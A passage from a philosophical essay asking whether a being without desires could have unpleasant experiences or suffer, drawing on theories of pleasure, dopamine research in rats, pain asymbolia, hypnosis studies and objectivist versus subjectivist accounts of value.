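One of his examples comes from Daniel Haybron. Your refrigerator whines because of a bad bearing, but you eventually stop noticing. When the compressor cuts out, the silence feels wonderful, and you realise that the noise had been spoiling your experience while you worked. Another example, involving pleasure, comes from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose patient lost his sense of smell after a head injury. The man had rarely thought about smells, but without the background smell of people, books and the city, his world suddenly became much poorer.

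Heathwood agrees that the noise was unpleasant and the smells were pleasant, but he thinks these people were aware of their sensations in a weak sense. You did not believe you were hearing a whine, and might have denied it if asked, yet you noticed when it stopped. Heathwood thinks this is enough awareness for you to have had an attitude to the noise. If it was spoiling your experience, it was bothering you, and to be bothered by something is to have an attitude to it. If you would not have noticed even the noise stopping, Heathwood is tempted to say that it was never part of your experience.

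According to Fanciullo, Bramble replies that when the refrigerator stops, you notice a pleasant feeling of relief, not the end of the noise. Bramble also doubts that the noise bothered you while you were unaware of it. Fanciullo agrees that Heathwood has given no independent reason to think it did.

Fanciullo instead thinks the unnoticed noise was not unpleasant. You were only *disposed* to find it unpleasant, and would have done so as soon as you thought about it. He compares this to being stressed about a project due tomorrow. You feel fine while you are absorbed in the work, but feel stressed again when you look up from it. He would explain the smells similarly. Sacks's patient is upset now because he wants to smell things and can't, and he will miss out on many pleasures in future, but he had not been enjoying smells all day without noticing.

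This seems at least as plausible as Bramble's account, so the refrigerator example does not refute attitudinal theories. Even if it did, it would not show that a feeling rock is possible. Someone who would switch the noise off if she thought about it has a latent wish to be rid of it, like the one Sidgwick noticed in his bather, and the rock has no such wish. If Bramble were right, his examples would support the possibility of a feeling rock indirectly, by refuting a theory that rules it out.

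### Good moods and blissful meditation

Attitudes are always about something, but moods don't seem to be. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg describe Emily, who has been feeling low in gloomy weather and wakes up cheerful one Saturday. "Nothing" would be a good answer if someone asked what she was cheerful about. An attitudinal theorist can say that Emily has a favourable attitude to the world in general, or to her own mood.

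That answer is harder to apply to some meditators, who report feeling intense bliss while having no thoughts or desires. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg argue that attitudinal theories make such a state impossible, since Heathwood's and Fred Feldman's both require the meditator to believe something about the object of her pleasure. They also cite a study of meditators' brain activity that is consistent with the reports, but they rely mainly on the reports themselves.

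The point about belief does not apply to Heathwood's 2007 definition, which only requires the subject to be acquainted with a sensation and favour it. A meditator might do this without thinking at all. But if she says she wanted nothing, the only reason to insist that she favoured her bliss is that the theory requires it. These reports are therefore some evidence for pleasure without desire. They are weaker evidence for suffering without desire, because it is easier to believe that someone wants nothing in bliss than in agony.

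### Liking without wanting

An attitudinal theorist can choose an attitude other than desire. In 1984 Parfit wrote that all pains are unwanted when people experience them, and are worse the more they are unwanted. In later work he distinguished wanting from *hedonic liking*, which is simply liking or disliking a sensation while having it. Some people, for example, hate the feel of velvet. They have no reason to, but they aren't making a mistake. According to Parfit, desires are different because people can have reasons to want things.

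Parfit also thought that people have further desires about what they like and dislike. In an example from the blog post *hedonism vs qualia preferentism* (2009), a mad scientist offers to rewire a music lover to enjoy hours of Britney Spears. The music lover is appalled, because he knows he would like the music and prefers not to like it. The example shows that liking something is different from wanting to like it. It does not show that anyone can like a sensation without favouring it at the time, since the music lover's preference comes before the liking.

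If disliking is not a kind of desire, then a rock that felt pain could dislike it and still want nothing. David Sobel would object, because he counts likings and dislikings as desires, which he calls hedonic desires (Tanyi 2011, *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*).

Heathwood's broad use of "desire" also makes pleasure and desire hard to separate. Feldman describes a scientist who makes himself dizzy for research and comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, although it is still not pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist really favours the feeling for its own sake, then he is attracted to it, which means he likes it and so finds it pleasant. The reply is good if desiring a sensation means favouring it in Heathwood's sense. But such a desire is very close to what Parfit calls liking, and neither has to involve any motivation to act.

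So part of the disagreement is about words. Imagine a rock that feels pain and has a negative attitude toward it, but has no tendency to do anything about it. Heathwood would say the rock wants the pain not to be occurring. Parfit could say it dislikes the pain but wants nothing. A preference utilitarian who uses "preference" as broadly as Heathwood uses "desire" should be concerned about this rock, but one who uses it to mean goals that guide action has no reason to be.

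### Does disliking something have a feel of its own?

Pallies and Dietz argue in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure* that attitudinal theorists face a problem whether or not the attitude they choose always comes with a particular feeling.

Suppose attitudes make no difference to how an experience feels. Bob has a terrible day. He loses his job, gets soaked in freezing rain and breaks a toe. His girlfriend leaves him, and he cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob has exactly the same experience, including every despairing thought, but the opposite attitudes. An attitudinal theorist would have to say that Twin Bob had a lovely day. Pallies and Dietz cannot make sense of this, and it is hard to disagree with them.

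An attitudinal theorist might answer that beer can taste the same to two people even though one loves it and the other hates it. But the one who hates it probably also feels disgust, so their overall experiences differ. The theorist might also say that someone with Twin Bob's attitudes would normally think different thoughts. That would make Twin Bob unlikely, but he would still be possible under the theory.

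If the attitude does come with a feeling, Twin Bob is impossible, because his opposite attitudes would make his day feel different. But then all pleasures have a feeling in common, or at least a family of feelings. Attitudinal theories therefore face the heterogeneity problem too, and their defenders can no longer use it against felt-quality theories.

Lin (2018), in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, defends a hybrid view on which the attitudes that make experiences pleasant themselves feel a certain way. Smithies agrees that being pleased is an attitude with its own feel. He thinks that all pleasure is pleasure about something, and that a pleasant sensation is a special case. A motorcyclist who has survived a crash can feel pleased to be alive even if an anaesthetic has numbed every sensation.

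Smithies explains felt desire in the same terms, as pleasure at the thought of having something or displeasure at the thought of not having it. A rock could then be displeased by its pain without feeling any desire for relief, as long as it never thought about being without the pain.

In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies ties pleasure more closely to desire, proposing a hybrid view on which pleasant experiences are those that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel. If unpleasantness works the same way, the rock's experience would have to dispose it to want relief. A rock that could never want anything does not seem to have that disposition, though one might say that it does and that something always prevents it from showing, as packing can keep a fragile vase from breaking.

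The table applies each theory to unpleasant experience.

| Theory | What makes an experience unpleasant | Could a being with no desires have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt-quality theories | How it feels | Yes |
| Sidgwick, as Shaver reads him | It appears undesirable to the subject | Yes, if things can appear undesirable to it |
| Heathwood | The subject desires, for its own sake, that it not be occurring | No, but the desire need not involve any tendency to act |
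| Parfit's later view | The subject dislikes it | Yes, unless disliking is a kind of desire |
| Smithies and Lin | The subject has a negative attitude that has its own feel | Yes, unless that attitude is a kind of desire |
| Pallies's hybrid | It disposes the subject to want it gone, because of how it feels | Only if it could have the disposition without ever having the desire |

Those who say "no" can reject different parts of the argument about Ruth, depending on whether they think her aversion has a feel. If it has none, a rock could have an experience that felt exactly like hers but was not unpleasant, and they would reject the premise that her agony warrants concern partly because of how it feels. If it does have a feel, removing it would change her experience, so a being without it could not feel exactly as she did. The first reply has the same problem as Twin Bob, since it implies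 that something could feel just like agony and not be unpleasant. The second is more plausible, but it needs a reason to call the felt aversion a desire and not merely a dislike.

### Unpleasantness without suffering

Perhaps the rock could feel bad without suffering. In the forum essay *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, St. Jules argues that the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness, and that suffering involves something more. This is probably desire of the kind psychologists call *motivational salience*, the way a threat or a craving pulls our attention towards it. If an experience were unpleasant but easy to ignore, we would call it mild suffering at most.

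This sense of "desire" differs from Heathwood's, since someone can be against a sensation that barely distracts her. It also means that suffering can vary both in how unpleasant it is and in how strongly it holds the sufferer's attention. St. Jules guesses that intense suffering seems morally urgent because of its strong hold on attention. He suggests that we would not mind an intensely unpleasant experience that had no effect on our attention, though he finds this harder to imagine than intense pleasure without such an effect. It takes experiments to find out whether the feeling and its effect on attention can occur separately in real people and animals, and he thinks the evidence on pain is unsettled.

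On this proposal, a feeling rock could have unpleasant experiences, but it could not suffer. Someone who uses "suffering" for any experience that feels bad will say that the rock does suffer. That person and a supporter of the proposal could agree about what the rock's existence is like and still disagree about how much it matters. If St. Jules is right about where the urgency comes from, the rock's experience could be as unpleasant as Ruth's but much less urgent.

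A commenter on the essay suggests defining suffering slightly differently, as displeasure plus involuntary attention to it, with wanting relief as a result. This makes the rock a harder case. Pain draws Ruth's attention away from everything else she might be thinking about, but a rock that felt only pain would have nothing else to attend to. One could say either that the pain doesn't capture the rock's attention at all or that it has the rock's complete attention.

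## What do brain science and medicine show about feeling without wanting?

A single real patient could settle part of the dispute about Ruth. If someone had a thoroughly unpleasant experience but no desire or disposition to be rid of it, theories that make desire part of unpleasantness would be false. Failing to find such a patient would prove less, since the state might be possible even if no human brain has produced it.

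None of the research described here contains a clear case of feeling without wanting, but some of it comes close. Some rats seem to enjoy sugar but will not go and get it, and some stroke patients laugh when a doctor sticks a needle in them. These rats and patients lack something that normally accompanies pleasure or pain, but it is hard to tell what.

### Rats that like sugar but will not fetch it

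In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, made rewards pleasant. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge recall that they believed this too, until Berridge's experiments on rats changed their minds.

Berridge used rats' facial reactions to judge how much they enjoyed a taste, because he needed a measure that didn't rely on how hard they would work for it. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. An experimenter can run a sweet solution straight into a rat's mouth, so that the rat doesn't have to approach it, and record the reactions. Berridge writes "liking" in quotation marks for what these reactions measure, and uses the word without quotation marks for conscious pleasure.

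Researchers used a toxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two regions deep in rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. Afterwards the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when sweet solution reached their mouths, they showed normal "liking" reactions, such as licking their lips, which they should not have done if dopamine caused pleasure. They could also learn to dislike a sweet flavour, and after aversion training they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that acts on a different chemical system made them "like" another sweet taste more.

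Raising dopamine increases motivation but still doesn't change "liking". When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more "liking" for it. Mice with a mutation that keeps their dopamine high work harder for sweet food without seeming to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull that a reward, or a reminder of one, has on attention and behaviour. This "wanting" is one form of the motivational salience that St. Jules thinks turns unpleasantness into suffering.

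Other chemical systems in the brain affect "liking". *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens increases rats' positive reactions to food. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several small brain regions where a local drug injection or stimulation can make sweetness more "liked", and adds another.

The rats without dopamine are the closest laboratory parallel to Tom, who floated blissfully in the sea without wanting his bliss to continue. They have certainly lost the motivation to seek pleasures, but they may not have lost all motivation concerning the taste in their mouths. Gaping and head-shaking help get rid of a bad taste, so a rat that does these things still has some disposition to end what it dislikes. Heathwood could also say that the rats favour the sweetness while it lasts, which is all the desire his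 theory of pleasure requires.

### Does dopamine really leave pleasure alone?

Measuring enjoyment by how rats lick gives a different result. Rats lick at a spout in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews experiments in which drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor also shortened the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant.

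*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies to evidence of this sort that licking depends partly on motivation, because a rat has to go to the spout and drink, whereas its face reacts to a taste that arrives without any effort. This is reasonable, but it means relying heavily on facial reactions. If researchers set aside every measure that dopamine affects, on the grounds that it must involve motivation, they will be left only with measures that dopamine does not affect.

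Studies of people are useful here because people can say what they enjoy. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them.

Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, which makes it a natural test of whether people can enjoy things without wanting them. Doctors have described some patients as having *anhedonia*, a common symptom of depression defined as a loss of interest or pleasure in things that people usually enjoy. This definition covers both wanting and liking. Someone who turns down every invitation may no longer enjoy parties, or she may enjoy them as much as ever but never feel like going. The supposedly anhedonic Parkinson's patients were more like the second case. They gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about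 getting them.

This is better evidence than rats' facial expressions that pleasure can survive a large loss of motivation. It does not show that everyone with anhedonia can still feel pleasure, since some people with depression may have lost their enjoyment as well. The patients also still had some motivation, because they agreed to taste the milkshakes and say what they thought of them.

### Wanting a drug without enjoying it

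Addiction provides evidence of the reverse, wanting without feeling. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated, intermittent use of drugs such as cocaine makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive, and that the change can last for years after they stop. Seeing the drug, or even vividly imagining it, then triggers a surge of "wanting". Because dopamine does not produce pleasure, the drug need not become more enjoyable, and may become less so. The theory applies only to vulnerable people. Between 25 and 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties later stop without help.

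A more traditional explanation, which ties motivation to feeling, is that people with addictions take drugs because they feel terrible without them. Robinson and Berridge accept that this is often part of the reason, but they point out that people relapse months after withdrawal has ended and that withdrawal from cocaine can be mild and short. They also doubt that addiction is just a habit, because getting drugs often means finding money, finding a dealer and negotiating, which nobody does automatically.

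In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave them salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any pleasure they could report or any change in heart or circulation that the researchers could detect. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a small dose of morphine that they thought was a placebo.

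Robinson and Berridge regard these as cases of "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. Bramble, who thinks we have pleasures we do not notice, could answer that the tiny dose felt very slightly good. The experiment does not rule this out, but the only evidence for it in the experiment is the button-pressing it is meant to explain.

So people can probably be motivated by something that gives them no pleasure, but it does not follow that they benefit from getting it. Suppose a man is trying to quit a drug he no longer enjoys, and he feels a surge of "wanting" for it. Few people would think this gives us much reason to give him the drug. A preference utilitarian can agree, because she can give weight to his considered preference to stop, but she cannot then treat every motivation as a preference that counts.

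### Patients who laugh at a pinprick

Philosophers discussing pain have relied mostly on a rare condition called *pain asymbolia*. It usually follows a stroke or a brain tumour, and people who have it say they feel pain but do not seem to mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about thirty.

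Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) ran the most systematic tests, reported in *Asymbolia for pain*. Their six patients all had damage on one side of the brain that included the insula, a fold of the cortex that responds to pain among other things. Griffith and Kind (2023) recount in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* that the doctors applied heat to the patients, pricked and pinched them, squeezed their Achilles tendons and pretended to hit them. Some of the patients laughed. None got angry, and some were strikingly cheerful and polite.

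The doctors also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, the patients first called a shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than 600 per cent greater in the patients. Berthier and his colleagues took these results to mean that the patients could feel pain about as well as anyone else. With three patients and five controls, it is hard to say whether the difference in pain threshold is meaningful.

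The patients were also indifferent to threats. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain 2014) collects reports of people with asymbolia who did nothing when an examiner came at them with a hammer or a knife. Some put their fingers into flames. One recognised the horn of an oncoming lorry but failed to get out of the way.

Asymbolia, in which people feel pain but do not mind it, is different from being unable to feel pain. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic condition, has felt almost no pain in her life, and has sometimes realised that she was burning herself only when she smelled it. Her case therefore cannot show whether a pain could be unpleasant to someone who did not want it to stop. But Bain points out that people who cannot feel pain still try to avoid injury, so the asymbolia patient who ignored the lorry must have lost something more than the unpleasantness of pain.

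Morphine can briefly have a similar effect. After a dose, some patients say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, say, based on anecdote, that such reports are common in emergency rooms. They admit that the effect is short-lived and ethically difficult to study, and that the people reporting it are very high. They still think it makes asymbolia seem less odd, as does *depersonalisation*, a feeling of detachment from one's own body or experiences. By some estimates, up to 70 per cent of people have this at least once.

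### Katja Grace's argument against hedonism

Katja Grace, a preference utilitarian, uses asymbolia and morphine to argue against hedonists. Some hedonists say they would not care about a being that wanted things but felt nothing, because only pleasure and pain make anything matter. Grace replies that pain cannot have this importance.

1. People with asymbolia, and people on morphine, say that they still have the sensation of pain but no longer care about it.
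2. So ordinary pain is made up of a sensation and a desire not to have that sensation.
3. The sensation by itself is no worse than the sensation of seeing red.
4. So what makes pain bad is the desire.

Grace allows that someone could accept this and still care only about felt desires. Her argument is therefore an objection to hedonism and does not show that we should care about a motivated computer.

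The second step is the weak one, because it includes the sensation and the desire but leaves out the unpleasantness. Perhaps asymbolia and morphine take away the unpleasantness, and the desire goes too because the patient no longer has anything to object to. A hedonist can then agree with Grace that the sensation alone is neutral, while holding that pain is bad because it is unpleasant and that these patients' pain is not unpleasant.

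The patients' reports and behavior fit this at least as well. According to Bain, Berthier's six patients reported no unpleasantness, and none winced. One of Stengel's patients said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". This could mean that the pain was not unpleasant, or that it was unpleasant and he did not care.

Grace could answer that unpleasantness is a desire not to have the sensation. Bain attributes a view like this to George Pitcher, and Heathwood's is similar. If they are right, losing the unpleasantness is losing the desire, and her second step is true. But asymbolia gives no reason to think they are right, because someone who thinks unpleasantness is a feeling would expect the same behavior from the patients. Her argument therefore assumes an attitudinal theory of unpleasantness, which she has to defend on other grounds.

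Her argument also covers only pain. With pleasure, the Parkinson's patients seem to have kept the feeling but lost much of the desire.

### Does the alarm go off?

The reply to Grace assumes that the patients' pain was not unpleasant. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein instead thinks that people with asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies, which would explain their responses to the hammers and the lorry as well as to the pinpricks.

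In the version of Klein's view that Bain discusses, people with asymbolia feel pain that is just as unpleasant as anyone else's. Bain compares this to a burglar alarm that goes off without anyone responding. On Nikola Grahek's older account, the system detects the burglar but the alarm never sounds. If this version of Klein's view were right, asymbolia would involve an unpleasant experience that does not motivate the person who has it, which is the kind of case a believer in feeling rocks is looking for.

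Bain objects that Klein cannot explain why patients in severe pain denied that it was unpleasant and never winced. He agrees with Klein that these patients could not care about their bodies, but he thinks this is why their pain was not unpleasant. For Bain, a pain is unpleasant when it represents damage to your body as bad for you. If someone no longer cares about her body, her pain still registers the damage but no longer represents it as bad for her.

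| Account of asymbolia | Do the patients feel pain? | Is it unpleasant? | Does it motivate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grahek | Yes | No | No |
| Klein, as Bain presents him | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bain | Yes | No | No |
| Griffith and Kind | Doubtful | No | No |

Bain's account helps the hedonist against Grace, but it doesn't support the existence of non-motivational suffering, because he thinks unpleasant pain always motivates a person to some extent, even if the person acts on a stronger motive. Klein's later work doesn't support it much either. As Griffith and Kind describe it, he treats pain as a command from the body, such as to keep weight off an ankle, and suffering as a further negative feeling about the command, so someone could receive the command without suffering.

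Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients were in pain. Two patients in a 1948 study repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Schilder and Stengel's first patient said that it hurt but she did not know what it was, and suggested it might be her heart. Many of the patients also had difficulty understanding speech, so their answers may not mean what they seem to.

Duval and Klein reply that some patients had no trouble with language, and that anyone whose pain had changed so strangely might struggle to describe it. Patients who never reported any pain may have been misdiagnosed. They also argue that a single well-documented patient would be enough to show that two functions are separable, which is a good reply to the complaint that asymbolia is rare. But even if the patients did feel pain, nearly everything they said and did suggests that it was not unpleasant, and a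 pain that is not unpleasant is not evidence about whether unpleasantness needs desire.

Patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain may be a little closer to a case of feeling without wanting. Bain reports that they said they could still feel the pain but no longer minded it, yet they winced and pulled away from new pains. He suggests that the operation made them less anxious about their chronic pain without making it less unpleasant. If so, the pain stayed unpleasant even when they worried about it less. But a person can stop worrying about a pain and still want it to go away.

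### Changing unpleasantness by hypnosis

Most of these patients had brain damage, and doctors examined many of them decades ago. Experiments on healthy volunteers are easier to control. Researchers usually ask volunteers to rate a pain's intensity and its unpleasantness separately. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) uses a standard comparison with a radio, in which intensity is like the volume and unpleasantness is like how much the sound bothers you.

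Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*, summarises experiments in which volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water (45 to 47.5°C) for a minute. When a hypnotist suggested that the pain was more or less unpleasant, their ratings of unpleasantness changed but their ratings of intensity hardly did. When the suggestions were about intensity, both ratings changed. It seems that stronger pain is normally more unpleasant, but that unpleasantness can also change by itself.

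Brain scans showed a matching difference. *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), by Rainville and his colleagues, reported that suggestions about unpleasantness changed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. A companion study, *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, found that suggestions about intensity changed activity in the primary somatosensory cortex. The samples were small and unusual. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* describes a scanning study by Rainville with eight participants, all highly susceptible to hypnosis. Such people may be inclined to report whatever the hypnotist suggests, though it would be surprising if they could also make their brain activity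 match their reports.

The experiments make it harder to believe that pain consists only of Grace's two parts, but they do not refute her. She could say that the hypnotist changed how much people wanted to be rid of the sensation, and that they were rating this desire. The ratings cannot show whether she is right. Feinstein and colleagues asked for one rating of how "unpleasant" or "bothersome" a pain was, as if these were the same. Someone who found a pain horrible but was not bothered by it would not know what rating to give.

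In a better experiment, volunteers would rate separately how bad a pain felt and how much they wanted it to stop, and the researchers would try to change only the desire. If people on some drug wanted relief much less but still rated the pain as just as bad, this would be good evidence against Heathwood and some evidence for Ruth.

### Roger's hand in the ice

Asymbolia and the hypnosis experiments both seemed to show where in the brain unpleasantness comes from. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives the now-standard account. Damage to the insula can leave people able to detect a painful stimulus without finding it unpleasant, and damage to the anterior cingulate cortex reduces the emotional and motivational side of pain.

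Feinstein and colleagues studied pain in a man they call Roger, who had survived a severe viral infection of the brain at 28. The infection destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex, and all of his amygdala, a region involved in fear. On four days he put a hand into water at 0°C and kept it there for as long as he could stand. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He rated the pain 10 out of 10 in three of the trials and 8.7 in the other.

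So a person can lose nearly all of these regions and still find pain extremely unpleasant. The researchers suspect that the regions help to regulate pain, since Roger's reactions were if anything excessive. They also point out that, when they wrote, nobody had replicated the finding that damage to the insula causes asymbolia. Berthier's patients had been tested soon after their strokes, and the damage often spread well beyond the insula.

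Surgeons have also cut the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain. Early reports said that patients still felt the pain but found it less distressing. But most of these studies had poor controls, and in the only two that tested a patient's response to painful heat or cold after the operation, the pain became more unpleasant.

Roger's case shows that we cannot tell from a scan of these regions whether someone's pain is unpleasant. It does not show that asymbolia is a mistake, because his brain had had decades to adapt. He found the pain more unpleasant than other people did and took his hand out sooner, so in his case unpleasantness and motivation rose together.

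### What would suffering without motivation look like?

Some of the evidence may not be about feeling. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected and babies born without most of their brain still make the usual faces at sweet tastes. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* takes this to suggest that lower parts of the brain also help produce the experience of liking. It might equally suggest that an animal can lick its lips without experiencing anything. Human behaviour can also mislead. In *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020) describe four people with epilepsy who acted as if they were in pain during seizures but reported feeling none.

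So the rats without dopamine are evidence of pleasure without seeking only if they feel something when they taste sugar. The Parkinson's patients avoid this problem, but there is no comparable evidence for suffering. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) describes the case closest to the reverse of asymbolia, a 57-year-old man who, after a stroke, had an unpleasant reaction to a stimulus without the normal sensation of pain. Duval and Klein say that many readers think he had a pain he could not locate. Even if he did feel unpleasantness without sensation, his case would not show that unpleasantness can occur without desire.

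A person who suffered without any wish or urge to be rid of her pain could in principle tell us about it, because she could still be willing to answer questions. She would say that the pain felt as horrible as any she had ever had, and that she did not mind at all whether it went on. None of the patients with asymbolia said this. They said that it hurt a bit or was nothing.

Someone who had lost nearly all motivation might be unable to say anything. Feinstein and colleagues mention patients from the 1950s with extensive brain damage that included the anterior cingulate cortex. They had *akinetic mutism*, meaning they were awake but hardly moved or spoke, and they seemed indifferent to pain. They may have felt nothing unpleasant, but a patient who was in agony and had no urge to do anything about it would have looked much the same to her doctors.

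## Is suffering bad because of how it feels or because the sufferer minds it?

Suppose one of those mute patients was in agony but did not mind it at all, and her doctors knew this. Someone who thinks agony is bad because of how it feels will say the doctors had a reason, for her sake, to give her morphine, while someone who thinks it is bad because people mind it will say they had none, since she didn't mind it.

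Both explanations are attractive because agony ordinarily feels terrible and people mind it. In *The Pleasure Problem and the Spriggean Solution*, Pallies presents the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true.

1. Some kinds of experience are bad for every possible being that has them.
2. An experience is bad for a being only if that being is not indifferent to experiences of that kind.
3. For any kind of experience, there could be a being that was indifferent to it.

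*Objectivists* accept claim 1 and reject claim 2, while *subjectivists* do the reverse. Both usually accept claim 3.

"Bad" here means bad in itself. Putting your hand in a fire is bad for you partly because it causes pain, but the pain is bad for you whatever else it leads to. Being indifferent to something means not caring about it in any way, so someone who dislikes a pain is not indifferent to it, even if disliking is not a kind of desire.

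### An alien with its hand in the fire

Pallies imagines a race of aliens, the ultra-Spartans, who sometimes have exactly the experience you would have if your hand were in an open flame. They have no tendency to avoid this experience, and it does not even distract them. To set injury aside, we can add that the flame does them no lasting harm.

A subjectivist has to say that an ultra-Spartan with his hand in the fire is no worse off than one with his hand in his pocket. This is hard to believe if you think about what his experience is like. Guy Kahane, an objectivist whom Pallies quotes, raises an objection like the one about Twin Bob. On the subjectivist's view, Kahane could be in exactly the same state as when he suffers excruciating pain, and yet the state might not be bad for him, or he might even enjoy it.

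Subjectivists also use a thought experiment about aliens. The ultra-ascetics drink cool water on a hot day and have exactly the experience you would have, but it doesn't appeal to them. It is hard to see how the experience is good for them. Heathwood compares their indifference to yours when you see the white of a page. If pleasure is just a feeling that humans happen to like, other creatures could have that feeling and be just as indifferent to it. Heathwood sees no reason to insist that the feeling would still be good for them. David Sobel asks what mistake someone would be making if he did not like the feeling.

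An objectivist can answer that he fails to respond to something good, just as the ultra-Spartan fails to respond to something bad. Rachels holds that it is fitting to be averse to what is bad for you, which would explain why the ultra-Spartan seems so odd. But the ultra-Spartan is unlikely to be persuaded. He knows exactly how the burn feels and could still say that his afternoon is going very well. The objectivist has to say that he is wrong, even though he has missed nothing about what his afternoon is like.

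That seems easier to accept about burning than about water. Each side has picked the example that suits it, but the two examples have the same structure. Anyone who agrees with objectivists about pain and subjectivists about pleasure therefore still has to explain why pain and pleasure should be treated differently.

The ultra-Spartan feels everything you would feel with your hand in a flame. If horror and the urge to pull away have a feel, he feels those too. He would then feel desperate to get his hand out, yet have no disposition to do so. A subjectivist might reasonably doubt that he is indifferent.

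### Itches and thunder

Pallies thinks ultra-Spartans are impossible, and that objectivists and subjectivists are therefore both right about value. On his view, burning is bad for everyone who feels it, and nobody who feels it is indifferent to it. He takes this solution from Timothy Sprigge, who held that pleasure and pain by their nature tend to affect what we do.

Anyone who feels itchy is disposed to try to scratch, though other motives may hold them back. Pallies argues that this connection is necessary, not just a law of nature like thunder following lightning. People learn about thunder by observing it, whereas someone who knows what an itch is like can already tell what an itchy person will try to do. Silent lightning is also easy to imagine, while an intense itch with no tendency even to try to scratch is very hard to imagine. Pallies concludes that pain and aversion have a similar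 connection.

The argument is suggestive but not decisive. We have all been scratching since infancy, so we may know what itchy people do from observation, and long habit could also explain why we struggle to imagine them doing otherwise. Even if Pallies is right, we can still ask whether burning is bad because of how it feels or because of the aversion that always comes with it. He accepts that this question remains, unless the feeling and the aversion are the same thing.

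### Does pain reveal its own badness?

If unmotivated agony is possible, how could anyone know it was bad? Rachels and Sharon Rawlette think people learn that pain is bad by feeling it.

Rachels argues that while you are in severe pain, the pain gives you evidence that it is bad in some way, and nobody else can have that evidence. Similarly, if you see an elderly woman driving a red sports car at twice the speed limit, you can tell a friend about it later, but you can't give him the evidence you had, as you could by showing him a newspaper article about someone's death. You don't need a special moral sense to detect the badness of pain, because pain is bad on account of how it feels, and you know how it feels. Rachels thinks that babies and animals have the same evidence but cannot recognise it as such.

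Rachels uses this argument against *nihilism*, the view that nothing really matters. He takes nihilism seriously, because value does not appear in physics, and it is hard to see why the universe would be better if its particles moved one way rather than another. But he thinks severe pain gives us stronger evidence against nihilism. Christine Korsgaard complains that people who argue like this are merely expressing confidence. Rachels replies that the confidence is appropriate, and invites readers to judge from their own experience of intense pain.

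Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that to be bad in itself is, by definition, to have the quality that all unpleasant experiences share. If we had never felt bad, she says, we might still have avoided things, but we would have had no idea what it was for something to be bad in itself. On her view, the badness of your pain is part of how it feels, so you don't have to infer it from the feeling.

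Korsgaard holds that pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it, and that this is why it helps to lie down. Rawlette answers that pain includes a feeling of badness as well as a bodily sensation, and that patients on morphine lose this feeling. Opponents say that these patients lose only their disposition to avoid the sensation. Rawlette replies that the badness of pain can't consist in avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without any conscious pain. She adds that it can't consist in a plan to avoid something, because newborn babies feel pain and do not make plans. These are good points, but they do not rule out that the badness consists in a simple wish for the pain to stop, which a baby could have.

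This way of learning about badness has a more general problem. Nearly everyone who has been in severe pain has minded it, so they know first-hand only that pain is bad when they mind it, and subjectivists agree with that. Rachels acknowledges that his argument about severe pain leaves open whether a feeling has value only in combination with something else, such as the subject's attitude to it. He argues separately that unpleasantness is intrinsic to experience.

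The ultra-Spartan's experience is exactly like yours, so if the way a burn feels is your evidence that it is bad, he has the same evidence. Yet he sees nothing bad about it. Rachels can say that babies miss this evidence because they are too unsophisticated, but that explanation wouldn't work for an ultra-Spartan who was a professor of ethics.

### From feeling bad to being bad

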